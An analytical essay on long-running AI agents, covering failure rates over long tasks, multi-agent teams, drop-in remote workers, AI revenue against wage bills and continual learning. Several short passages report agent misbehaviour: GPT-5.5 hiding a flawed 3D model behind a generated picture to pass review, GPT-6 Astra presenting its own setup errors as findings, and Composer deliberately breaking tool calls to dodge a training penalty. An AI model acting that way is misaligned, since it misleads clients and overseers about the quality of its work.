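In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. Hamilton (2026) had fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the rate change during a task, and the rate seemed to fall. The chance of success on a task of length L becomes 2^(−(L/h)^κ), where h is the task length at which that chance is 50% and a κ below 1 means a falling failure rate. Hamilton estimates κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

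With a κ of 0.6, one attempt at the 40-hour project succeeds 20 percent of the time. Retrying the whole project until it succeeds takes about 197 hours, and doing it in eight checked parts takes about 63, so splitting saves two-thirds of the work instead of nine-tenths. Splitting without checks lowers the chance of success from 20 percent to under 3 percent, because each new part begins in the riskiest phase and all eight must succeed.

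*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curve can't settle whether the rate really falls. Averaging tasks of the same length but different difficulty makes the rate appear to fall even when it is constant within every task. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. In METR's original data, these runs give weak evidence that the rate rises within a task for five leading models, which would make splitting more valuable. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

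Differences in difficulty also weaken the case for retrying. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon. A part of a project that was this hard for the agent would fail its check however many fresh sessions attempted it, and someone would have to divide the work differently.

Splitting a project among agents can help even without checks if a long history makes an agent less accurate. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) compares this loss with the information lost at each handoff. In the paper's invented example, an agent checks one transaction per step, and its error rate rises from about 1 percent at the start to 19 percent at the hundredth. On these figures, one agent would get all 100 right about 0.002 percent of the time. Agents replaced every five steps would do so about 16 percent of the time, even with a loss of 2 percent at each handoff.

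They also ran a real test on one model and predicted that splitting would start to perform better at ten steps. It did perform better at all three lengths they tried, which were 20, 50 and 100 steps.

For jobs that fit in one context window, a single agent often does at least as well as a team of agents at the same cost. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared the two on questions that require several linked facts, giving each the same budget of thinking tokens. A summary can't contain more information about the task than the text it came from, so if the single agent uses its whole context well, handoffs can only lose information. *PACE* (2026) notes that in Tran and Kiela's results, debate between agents led only at 100 tokens, too few for either side to finish reasoning. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure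 Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with three roles tied with one agent despite using two to three times the computing power.

### Where dividing the work fails

The compiler had test suites and GCC for comparison, the puzzle had exact answers to vote on, and OpenAI could check its proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical reasoning. Most business plans have no equivalent check. If the checks in the eight-part project missed one in ten bad parts, then under Ord's original model the finished project would be sound only about 72 percent of the time, even though every part had passed. If a person has to do the checking instead, reviewing many short parts quickly uses up the human attention that agents were supposed to save.

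When one agent hands work to another, the new agent also loses any information that wasn't written down. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that shortening a history usually means irreversibly choosing what to keep, and that it is hard to know what later steps will need. Anthropic's hosted service therefore stores a full log outside the context window, where a new session can look up the events before a particular decision. According to The Decoder, Cursor had later agents record decisions in shared design documents and maintain their own field guide.

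Such records help an agent only if it knows what to look for. A person who had spent two weeks on the compiler would probably remember which parts were fragile without checking any notes. Carlini's agents often listed failed approaches when they got stuck on a bug, but they still spent a good deal of time getting oriented in every new session.

Agents also get in one another's way as their number grows. Cursor first gave 20 agents equal status and a shared file for claiming tasks. They spent most of their time waiting for access to the file, and together did only as much work as one to three agents. They also tended to make small, safe changes and avoid the hard problems. Cursor fixed much of this by having some agents plan the work and others carry it out. It then had to tolerate a small, steady rate of errors, because when it required perfect code at every step, many agents tried to fix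 the same trivial mistake.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) measured another problem that narrow roles create. They asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose which mattered more. The researchers compared a lone agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model.

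With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the lone agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, found harm less often and were less likely to fix it when they did. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap across models. Srinivasan and colleagues call the pattern diffusion of responsibility, after the tendency of human bystanders to leave an emergency to someone else.

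Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one coder who could change any part of the project. The evidence comes only from Claude models. On a second task, a news recommender, Mythos Preview's gap was only 3 points and diffusion of responsibility explained less. Still, the remedy puts one agent in charge of the whole project, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to avoid unified agency by dividing the work.

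### Is the group one agent?

Capping each session won't prevent unified agency if 2,000 short sessions add up to a single agent, and there is a good case that they do. The compiler project's sessions worked toward one goal for two weeks, responded to failed tests and kept a record of what they had tried. That comes close to meeting AE-1, the agency indicator, especially if the growing record counts as learning. If a resent history can join the README agent's separate model calls into one agent, a folder of notes can probably do the same for separate sessions.

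The parts of an agent are also easy to replace without losing the project's goal or accumulated results. In Anthropic's hosted service, a new harness can take over after a crash and continue from the log. OpenAI switched its agents to a further trained version of the model during the project that produced the Navier–Stokes proof.

A group can also reach a judgement that most of its members reject. Suppose three agents must delay a software release if a bug is both serious and fixable. One thinks it is both, another thinks it is only serious, and the third thinks it is only fixable. Two agents think the bug is serious and two think it is fixable, so if the group decides each question by majority, it must delay the release, even though two of the three agents would vote against a delay. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and some take it as a reason to treat groups as agents with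 judgements of their own.

On the other hand, a shared goal and a shared folder may be no more than good organisation, and some of the unity in these projects came from the people running them. Carlini wrote the goal and designed the tests, and his harness had no process for managing high-level goals. When the 16 agents kept overwriting one another's fixes, Carlini reorganised the work. OpenAI's staff likewise decided which problem should get more agents.

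Companies also give us a reason to doubt the step from agency to experience. A company can pursue goals for decades, keep records and correct its mistakes, yet few people think it feels anything beyond what its employees feel. Someone who takes AE-1 seriously could reply that agency is only one of fourteen indicators and that companies lack others, such as a global workspace. But agents that exchange occasional handoff notes don't obviously have one either.

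Cursor's later system has a better claim to being a unified agent than Carlini's, because its root planner keeps track of the whole project and receives reports from the agents below it. The planner alone may be a stronger candidate for a unified agent than the group. Limiting each worker to an hour would not affect the planner, but a time limit on the planner would force it to hand the goal to a successor, perhaps with the same notes and plan.

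## The drop-in remote worker: agents paid like staff

The largest revenue forecasts assume that employers will pay for AI from wage budgets instead of software budgets, because companies spend far more on staff than on software. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. He predicts a "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that joins a company much as a new employee does. It would read the company's documents, message colleagues, use the same programs, and spend weeks completing a project on its own.

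### The case for an AI employee

Aschenbrenner first forecasts how skilled AI models will become. GPT-2, from 2019, could sometimes write a few coherent sentences, and four years later GPT-4 did well in high-school exams. He extrapolated the growth in computing power and the improvement in algorithms, and expected another jump of that size by about 2027, from the level of a bright high-school student to that of an expert. This forecast has held up well, at least where a program can check the answer, as it could with the Navier–Stokes proof.

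An AI model needs more than skill to do a worker's job. A chatbot that can answer any question about tax law still can't run an audit, because an audit takes weeks and the auditor has to notice when the plan isn't working. Aschenbrenner thinks developers can fix this by giving models background knowledge about the company, more time to reason, and the use of a computer. The evidence is mixed. METR's task horizons have grown quickly on clean technical work, but OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of the in-house research tasks that take a person two to four hours.

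He also expects these agents to be easy to adopt. Weaker AI tools require a company to clean up its data, write procedures and rearrange jobs, and many managers put that off. An agent that takes instructions like a new hire would need much less of this. Companies might skip the weaker tools and buy the agent as soon as it works, so AI revenue could rise quite suddenly.

If an agent can do a remote worker's job, an employer will compare its price with a salary. White-collar workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year worldwide, and Aschenbrenner argues that automating even a fraction of their jobs would pay for a trillion-dollar computing cluster. OpenAI's reported prices of up to $20,000 a month per agent are on the scale of salaries.

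But a seller can be paid from a customer's wage budget without offering an agent that works alone for weeks. Fin's customers, for example, pay for resolved support tickets that staff would otherwise have handled, and each run can end when the ticket closes.

### Ordinary jobs or research

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have emphasised what AI could do for research and development. In 2025 Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil took the opposite view in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They argue partly from history, estimating that R&D has contributed only about 20 percent of labour productivity growth, according to the summary in *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post.

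Barnett and Erdil also write that most of a researcher's tasks depend on agency, handling images and other media, and staying coherent over long stretches of work, not just on reasoning. They argue that an AI system that could do a researcher's whole job could also do most other jobs, which together are worth much more.

The historical share is a weak guide if AI makes research grow far faster than it ever has. The point about whole jobs is more persuasive. It matters for a horizon cap because it includes agency and long coherence among the abilities that full automation requires. That doesn't mean most revenue requires them too. OpenAI's agents already do a lot of its research work without replacing any researcher completely, and the same could happen in accounting or law. Also, Barnett and Erdil estimate value to the whole economy, and AI companies would collect only part of that.

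### From $30 trillion to revenue

Shortly before Anthropic went public, investors heard a $30 trillion market estimate based on the whole value of such work. This is a total addressable market, meaning what a company could sell if it won every possible customer. The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* traces the figure to a report in The Wall Street Journal, which called such estimates especially "squishy".

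In Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026), the investor Alex Brunicki explains that Anthropic can count towards its market all the human labour its systems could theoretically replace, in fields such as law, accounting and engineering. Uber used a similar approach in 2019 to claim a $6 trillion market, and SpaceX recently claimed $28.5 trillion. Anthropic claims more than $40 trillion in its prospectus.

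Getting from a wage bill to revenue takes three more numbers:

R = W × a × p × k

Here *W* is the yearly wage bill, *a* is the share of that work that AI does, *p* is the price of the AI's work as a fraction of the wage, and *k* is the fraction of that price that goes to model developers. The rest goes to companies such as Cursor that build products on the models. The table uses $30 trillion for *W*, and all its percentages are assumptions.

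| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI does (*a*) | 5% | 15% | 40% |
| Wages for that work | $1.5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $12 trillion |
| Price as a fraction of the wage (*p*) | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Customers' spending | $300 billion | $900 billion | $3.6 trillion |
| Fraction kept by model makers (*k*) | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Model makers' revenue | $120 billion | $450 billion | $2.2 trillion |

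The low case is close to what Anthropic and OpenAI together already earn, about $131 billion a year at their latest annualized rates. Much of that revenue, though, comes from consumers and from tools that help workers without replacing them. In the middle case, all model makers together would earn 1.5 percent of the $30 trillion.

The price matters as much as the amount of work. A deep research report that costs a developer $3 can replace four hours of a specialist's time, worth about $240, which makes *p* roughly 1 percent. Anthropic's share price after its first day of trading implied revenue of about $350 billion in five years. Suppose Anthropic earns 40 percent of all model makers' revenue and *k* is one half. If customers pay 20 percent of the wage, AI would have to do 29 percent of the $30 trillion of work for Anthropic to reach $350 billion. If they pay 1 percent, Anthropic would earn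 only $60 billion even if AI did all the work.

Revenue from agents could exceed the wage bill, though. A company that would never spend $240 on a report about a minor supplier might order fifty at $3 each, and no wage statistic includes that demand. The formula is therefore reasonable for estimating revenue from replacing workers, but not revenue from work that nobody used to do.

### Freelance projects from start to finish

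The *Remote Labor Index* estimates how much paid work AI can finish to a client's standard. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI launched it in October 2025. Its 240 projects come from 358 freelancers in 23 fields, who earned a combined $144,000 for them, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplied only a voice recording. Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and an average of 28.9.

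The agent gets the client's brief and files, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and up to 24 hours of elapsed time. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which reports the July 2026 results, describes a second agent that reviews the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for changes. Human judges then compare the result with the professional's version. The score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

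The last column of the table divides the spending limit by the success rate to give the maximum average cost per accepted project, including the cost of failed attempts.

| Model | Reported | Score | Spending limit per project | Maximum cost per accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | October 2025 | 2.5% | No figure | No figure |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | $50 | About $800 |
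| Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | $50 | About $600 |
| Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | $150 | About $950 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | No figure | No figure |
| Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | No figure | No figure |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | No figure | No figure |

In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, Hinchcliffe (2026) reports the November scores from Anthropic's comparison of the models. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this gain enough on its own to show that the model can do previously impossible tasks. The best score has doubled about every three months since launch, but that pace can't last much longer because the maximum is 100 percent.

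The freelancers earned an average of $600 per project. In July, a client who tried an agent on every project could have spent about that much or more per success, although most runs stopped below the spending limit. If Fable 5.2 had the same $150 limit as Fable 5, an accepted project would cost at most about $360. At that price, an agent starts to compete with the freelancer, as long as checking its work is cheap.

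Checking agents' work is still expensive. An automated judge tested by the Center for AI Safety passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did. In one case, GPT-5.5 had covered up a badly formed 3D model of a bathroom with a convincing picture from an image generator. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look at it, which is the kind of work agents still do badly.

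The results also weaken the link between wages and task horizon. In the July results, agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that took people longer. They failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours. The 24-hour limit effectively caps running time, and each project is a separate job that needs no memory of the others. An AI company could therefore win a lot of freelance work without selling agents that can run for more than a day or remember earlier projects.

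However, freelance work is the easiest kind to hand over to an agent, because the client has already written a brief for a stranger. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) warn that these projects are so self-contained that even high scores on them would not mean AI could automate whole digital professions.

### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gave models several of his own work tasks, and they failed them all. One task was to move an article from Google Docs to the newsletter service Substack. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* reports that the agent moved part of the text but made a mess of the footnotes. Ho gave it a 10 percent chance of completing the whole task by the end of the year.

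The October trial was larger, with 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded each result against the standard they would expect of an employee, so a score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

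Leaving such an agent alone for weeks is risky because it may report its own mistakes as findings. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and allowed them so few tokens that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. An employee who did this would mislead everyone who used the result, and an unsupervised agent might spend days building on it.

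Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable 5.2 had reached 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent by November, but that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to stop at their first attempt, and they rated their own work above better work by people, which makes them less reliable as their own reviewers.

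Agents that fall short of the employee standard can still save wages. If an agent's draft turns an eight-hour task into three hours of checking and repair, the employer saves five hours of work and keeps the employee. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

A newer benchmark, ORGWorld, comes closer to testing a drop-in remote worker. It puts agents through simulated nine-hour workdays in which they must follow the organisation's rules as their responsibilities change. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20 percent. If each day's result were independent of the others, Fable 5.2 would complete all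 five days of a working week about 16 percent of the time (0.696⁵).

### Slow adoption

Even a model that passed all these tests might take years to replace many workers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. A bank that buys an agent able to approve loans, for example, still has to decide who answers for a bad loan, which records the agent may read, and how auditors will review its decisions. The three also see a widening gap between AI's performance on work that a program can verify and on open-ended work.

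Aschenbrenner would reply that companies already solve these problems whenever they hire someone. A new loan officer also needs a manager, access to records and a probation period. This is fair, but it assumes that agents fail in ways managers recognise. A manager used to supervising careless junior employees may not expect an agent to do expert analysis and then mistake a setup error for a discovery.

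Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $14 billion in February to $81 billion at the end of October, but little of that money seems to be replacing salaries. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. At an assumed $100,000 each, those jobs would have paid about $10 billion a year, an eighth of Anthropic's annualized revenue alone. The count leaves out companies that hired fewer people, so employers could have saved much more. Still, these figures are consistent with employers mostly buying AI in addition to employing staff, as they do when a programmer uses Claude Code.

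### Competition and falling prices

Replacing an employee with an agent may save the employer a great deal without earning the AI company much. If two agents can do the same job, their sellers will undercut each other until the price is near the cost of computing, however high the employee's salary was. Brunicki expects pressure on Anthropic from specialised models that companies build on cheaper open-source systems. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists token prices 20 percent below those of Fable 5.1, though the new model is better. Consumers already keep much of the benefit. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI is worth $172 billion a year more to Americans than they pay for it.

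A company with a clearly better model can charge more for a while. Fable 5.2's score on the Remote Labor Index is almost twice that of the next best model in Anthropic's comparison, so on many projects a client's alternative is still a person. Mantell and Stewart report that in cybersecurity, the best open-weight model matches the leading closed models of six or seven months earlier. If other fields are similar, a lead over free open-weight models might last about half a year, and Anthropic would need new abilities to sell each time its lead ran out.

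Competition from cheaper models also complicates Barnett and Erdil's argument. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks, and they expect AI's impact to become more concentrated in fields such as chip design and finance. Even if broad automation creates most of the value, as Barnett and Erdil expect, cheap models could do most of the work while the leading companies earn their money in a few demanding fields.

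### Jobs that come apart

Employers may also divide up a job before anyone sells an agent that can do all of it. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, notes that in most jobs, using a computer is one task among many. Suppose an office worker has 20 equal tasks a week and agents can do 16 of them. An agent can't replace that worker, because four tasks remain. But if agents do the 80 automatable tasks of five such workers, one person can do the other 20. The company saves 80 percent of the wages, and every agent run can be short.

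To save that money, the company has to redesign five jobs, which is the slow process that a drop-in worker was supposed to avoid. Dividing the work reduces the need for long-horizon agents but makes the adoption problem worse. A company in a hurry might pay extra for an agent that can take over a job without changes to the job.

When the company hands over the tasks, it can also lose knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as why one client gets a discount. The remaining employee can supply much of that knowledge. The company would need a persistent agent mainly to replace this employee, whose pay makes up a fifth of the original wages, and the agent might have to learn on the job.

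## Whether agents must learn on the job to earn a worker's pay

If agents can't pick up a workplace's unwritten knowledge on the job, employers may never pay them anything like a salary, however skilled the models become. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case for this view in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He thinks models lack continual learning, the ability to make lasting improvements from experience after deployment. A horizon cap that limited persistence would directly restrict this ability.

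### Patel's argument

Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to clean up transcripts, choose clips to post and help him write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these jobs, and they didn't improve with practice. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things about what he and the audience liked. His argument has four steps:

1. Employees are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and improve with practice.
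2. A model may learn a user's taste during a session, but it starts the next session without that knowledge.
3. Written notes and instructions can't replace this kind of learning.
4. AI revenue will therefore stay far below what employers pay in wages until developers solve continual learning.

He uses saxophone lessons to illustrate the trouble with notes. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. Suppose the teacher instead sends each student away after the first mistake and gives the next student, who has never touched a saxophone, notes on what went wrong. No student will play Charlie Parker on the first attempt, however good the notes become.

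Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, fewer than 25 percent of white-collar jobs would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever later agreed with him that continual learning is important.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel compares AI revenue with wages, as Aschenbrenner does. He argues that companies would gladly spend trillions of dollars a year on AI if it could do the same work as their staff. He rejects slow adoption of new technology as the reason they don't yet spend this much, because companies hire people all the time, and an AI that could do the job would be easier to take on than a new employee.

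### Jobs that depend on context

The claim that employees earn their pay by accumulating context is truer of some jobs than others. One of Patel's examples is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that image classification was a textbook problem that a model could easily learn. But each lab prepares its slides differently, and nobody will build a separate training process for every small judgement in every lab. A new colleague would learn to make the judgement from a few corrections. Freelance work, such as the projects in the Remote Labor Index, depends much less on this kind of learning.

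In a comment on the June essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that AI falls short in most useful tasks for reasons other than an inability to learn on the job, often because models are confused or bad at working as agents. Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work partly supports him. A model mistook a setup error for a discovery, and that mistake had little to do with unfamiliarity with Epoch. Still, an employee whose manager pointed out such a mistake would probably avoid it the next month, while a model with no record of the conversation might repeat it.

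### Fitting six months into the context window

Models do learn within a session. When Patel rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model his version, its suggestions for the next paragraph improved. This is in-context learning, in which a model adapts to the text in its context window while its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. If the window could hold six months of work, the agent might never need to start over.

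In a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Anthropic's Dario Amodei described in-context learning as a somewhat weaker and shorter-term form of learning on the job, and noted that a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. He thought that in-context learning, combined with the broad skills models acquire in training, might be enough for AI to match the best human experts, and would certainly be enough for "trillions of dollars of revenue". He also saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two.

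Longer context windows need a lot of memory, because the model stores intermediate results for every token it has read. In June 2026 the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* reported 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B, an older open-weight model. At that rate, a million tokens need 320 gigabytes. If a week's work produces a million tokens, which is only a guess, six months of work would need more than 8 terabytes for a single agent. Newer designs can reduce this considerably, but an hour of video uses about a million tokens, so a video editor's experience would fill even a very large window within days.

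Models also tend to get worse as the context grows. Amodei suggests this may happen when developers train a model on shorter contexts than customers use, and he treats longer contexts as an engineering problem. But *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents can't yet reliably improve over long deployments and that bigger context windows won't fix this, because attention degrades over long contexts and every session eventually ends.

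### Notes that work and notes that don't

Most agents that remember anything between sessions do so through stored notes, such as the progress files that coding agents leave for their successors. Patel found that notes could fail even in coding. When Claude Code replaced a long history with a summary, it would often undo an improvement he and the agent had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it.

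Amodei replied that customers rarely complain that Claude hasn't worked at their company for a year. A new programmer might need six months to understand a large codebase, but a model can read it into its context. Patel thinks this makes coding a special case, because the code serves as an external memory, which few other jobs have. They agree about how coding agents work but disagree about how many other jobs leave enough of a written record.

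Banking rules are an example of knowledge that people can write down. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested whether notes help an agent that serves simulated bank customers. The agent could search about 700 policy documents and attempted each of 97 tasks four times, with the other tasks in between. One version kept no notes. Another was told after each attempt only whether it had succeeded, and wrote itself a rule about what to do or avoid. A third also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

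Learning from the verdict alone raised the success rate of Mistral Large, an open-weight model, to 1.6 times the baseline, and learning from corrections raised it to 2.6 times. Corrections raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 24.8 to 39.7 percent. The latter figure is an average that includes the first attempt, when the notes contained little useful information. If Sonnet's first attempt matched its baseline, it must have succeeded about 45 percent of the time on the other three attempts.

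The improvement is large, but the agent faced the same tasks again, often after receiving the answers. Without notes, Mistral never solved 84 of the 97 tasks. With corrections, it solved 22 of these at least once and kept failing the other 62. Tablan and his co-authors also work for a company that makes the memory system they tested. The experiment refutes the strongest form of Patel's claim about notes, since a rule such as "when a customer reports this problem, check that account first" can carry over. But it doesn't show that notes can teach an agent to edit a podcast.

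*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to a real career. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 series of five assignments, covering 89 roles in fields such as finance, law and healthcare. Later assignments build on knowledge or files from earlier ones, and the agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The models' weights stay fixed, but agents can keep memories and reusable procedures. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of the 600 assignments and finished 23.3 percent of the series. These scores include a second try with feedback after each failure, which added a median of 5.3 percentage points across the 17 systems tested.

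An agent with a constant 75 percent chance of passing each assignment it reached would finish every assignment in 24 percent of the series and pass 46 percent of all assignments. The best system's scores are almost the same, so they show no obvious sign that it improved with experience. Later assignments may be harder, though, and some learning could have offset the extra difficulty. Comparing agents with and without their notes would help settle this.

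A growing store of notes creates new problems. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a coding agent that learns a rule from one family of bugs, then applies it to another family where it doesn't belong. A person usually has some sense of when a lesson applies, but a retrieval system may match two problems only because they use similar words.

### Changing the weights

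*Continual Learning Exam* describes all these methods with one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, *s* is whatever the harness saves outside them, *e* is the latest experience, and *U* is the procedure that turns experience into an update. An agent that only keeps notes changes *s* but not θ. In-context learning may change neither, in which case the agent loses what it learned when the session ends. If Patel's saxophone analogy holds, some skills require changing θ.

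A developer can fine-tune a model periodically by training it on records of recent work and releasing a new version. Greenblatt thought that fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, but that nobody had turned this into an easy product. The founders of Engram, a start-up, make a similar case in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. They want to apply the training methods that big laboratories use for maths and coding to each company's own context. A more ambitious approach is to update the model's weights continually while it is in use.

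Both approaches risk catastrophic forgetting, in which new training badly damages older abilities. Researchers have known about it since 1989. A model that learns one law firm's drafting style might become worse at arithmetic. Developers can reduce the risk by mixing old examples into the new training, restricting changes to important weights, or keeping the main model fixed and training a small add-on. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls the problem "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, though he has just co-founded a company to build agents that learn continually. Chan's *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* investigates whether a model that can infer its task from context will make more targeted changes to its weights.

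A lack of data may be a bigger obstacle. A person can learn a lot from one awkward meeting, but training usually needs far more examples than a single job provides. Patel describes a possible solution called on-policy self-distillation. At the end of a long session, the model has learned useful things that exist only in its context. Developers train a copy without that context to make the same predictions as the model that has it. This gives the copy feedback on every token instead of one grade for the whole job.

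He also discusses a more speculative method, in which an AI builds simulations of its workplace and practises in them. The program EfficientZero did something like this with Atari games. After two hours with an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a human beginner, because it played dozens of simulated games for each step of the real one. But an office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

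*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that continual learning through weight updates may be closer than commonly assumed. As of June 2026, though, Patel knew of no deployed model that learned different things for different users this way. Commercial agents such as Codex and Claude Cowork mostly rely on saved memories and procedures.

### Revenue without continual learning

In December 2025 Patel underestimated AI companies' revenue by putting it four orders of magnitude below knowledge workers' wages. With wages at $30 trillion, that would be $3 billion, but Amodei put Anthropic's annualized revenue alone at about $10 billion at the start of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI now earn $131 billion a year, or 0.4 percent of those wages.

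Patel also predicted that AI companies would earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, after significant progress on continual learning. Anthropic and OpenAI are already two-thirds of the way to $200 billion by selling models whose weights don't change with use. This growth is strong evidence that agents that don't retain what they learn on the job can support a very large business.

It is much weaker evidence against the claim about wages. Revenue could triple and still be little more than 1 percent of the wage bill, and much of it comes from coding, where the written record is unusually good. Amodei's projection of trillions in revenue is equally untested. If agents began to sell as well for jobs that leave few records, such as editing video or managing a difficult client, that would be stronger evidence against Patel's view than another year of growth in coding.

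Patel now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly by 2027 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). Earlier in 2026, he would have said this was most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will soon automate AI research, because experiments in that field give clear results, as proofs do in mathematics.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made a similar argument in reply to the original essay. He gave even odds of continual learning by the end of 2028, because he expected automated research to speed up its invention. In December 2025 Patel had found it very implausible that an AI without a child's ability to learn could work out how to build that ability.

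In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still holds that employers can't replace whole jobs without continual learning, which he now thinks AI may help to invent. He says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor".

### One agent's experience or everyone's

Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, already learns from use, but it doesn't learn about any one user. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, and programmers accept some suggestions and reject others. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company turns these choices into training. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns the model 0.75 points, a rejected one costs 0.25, and silence earns nothing. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

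0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model learns to make a suggestion only when that chance is above 25 percent. Cursor could release a new version and collect data for the next in an hour and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a rate 28 percent higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had to reject far fewer.

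Cursor later applied the method to Composer, the model behind its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version every five hours, using billions of tokens from customers' sessions. The gains were small, with Composer's edits 2.3 percent more likely to stay in the code and users sending 3.1 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. The model also learned some bad habits. Cursor at first discarded examples with broken tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failing by making broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail.

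This learning is pooled, so every customer gets a slightly better model, but the model lacks information about why one particular customer rejects a certain kind of change. An agent needs its own learning history, or at least one that belongs to the customer, to learn that. Cursor was still only exploring versions for single organisations in March 2026.

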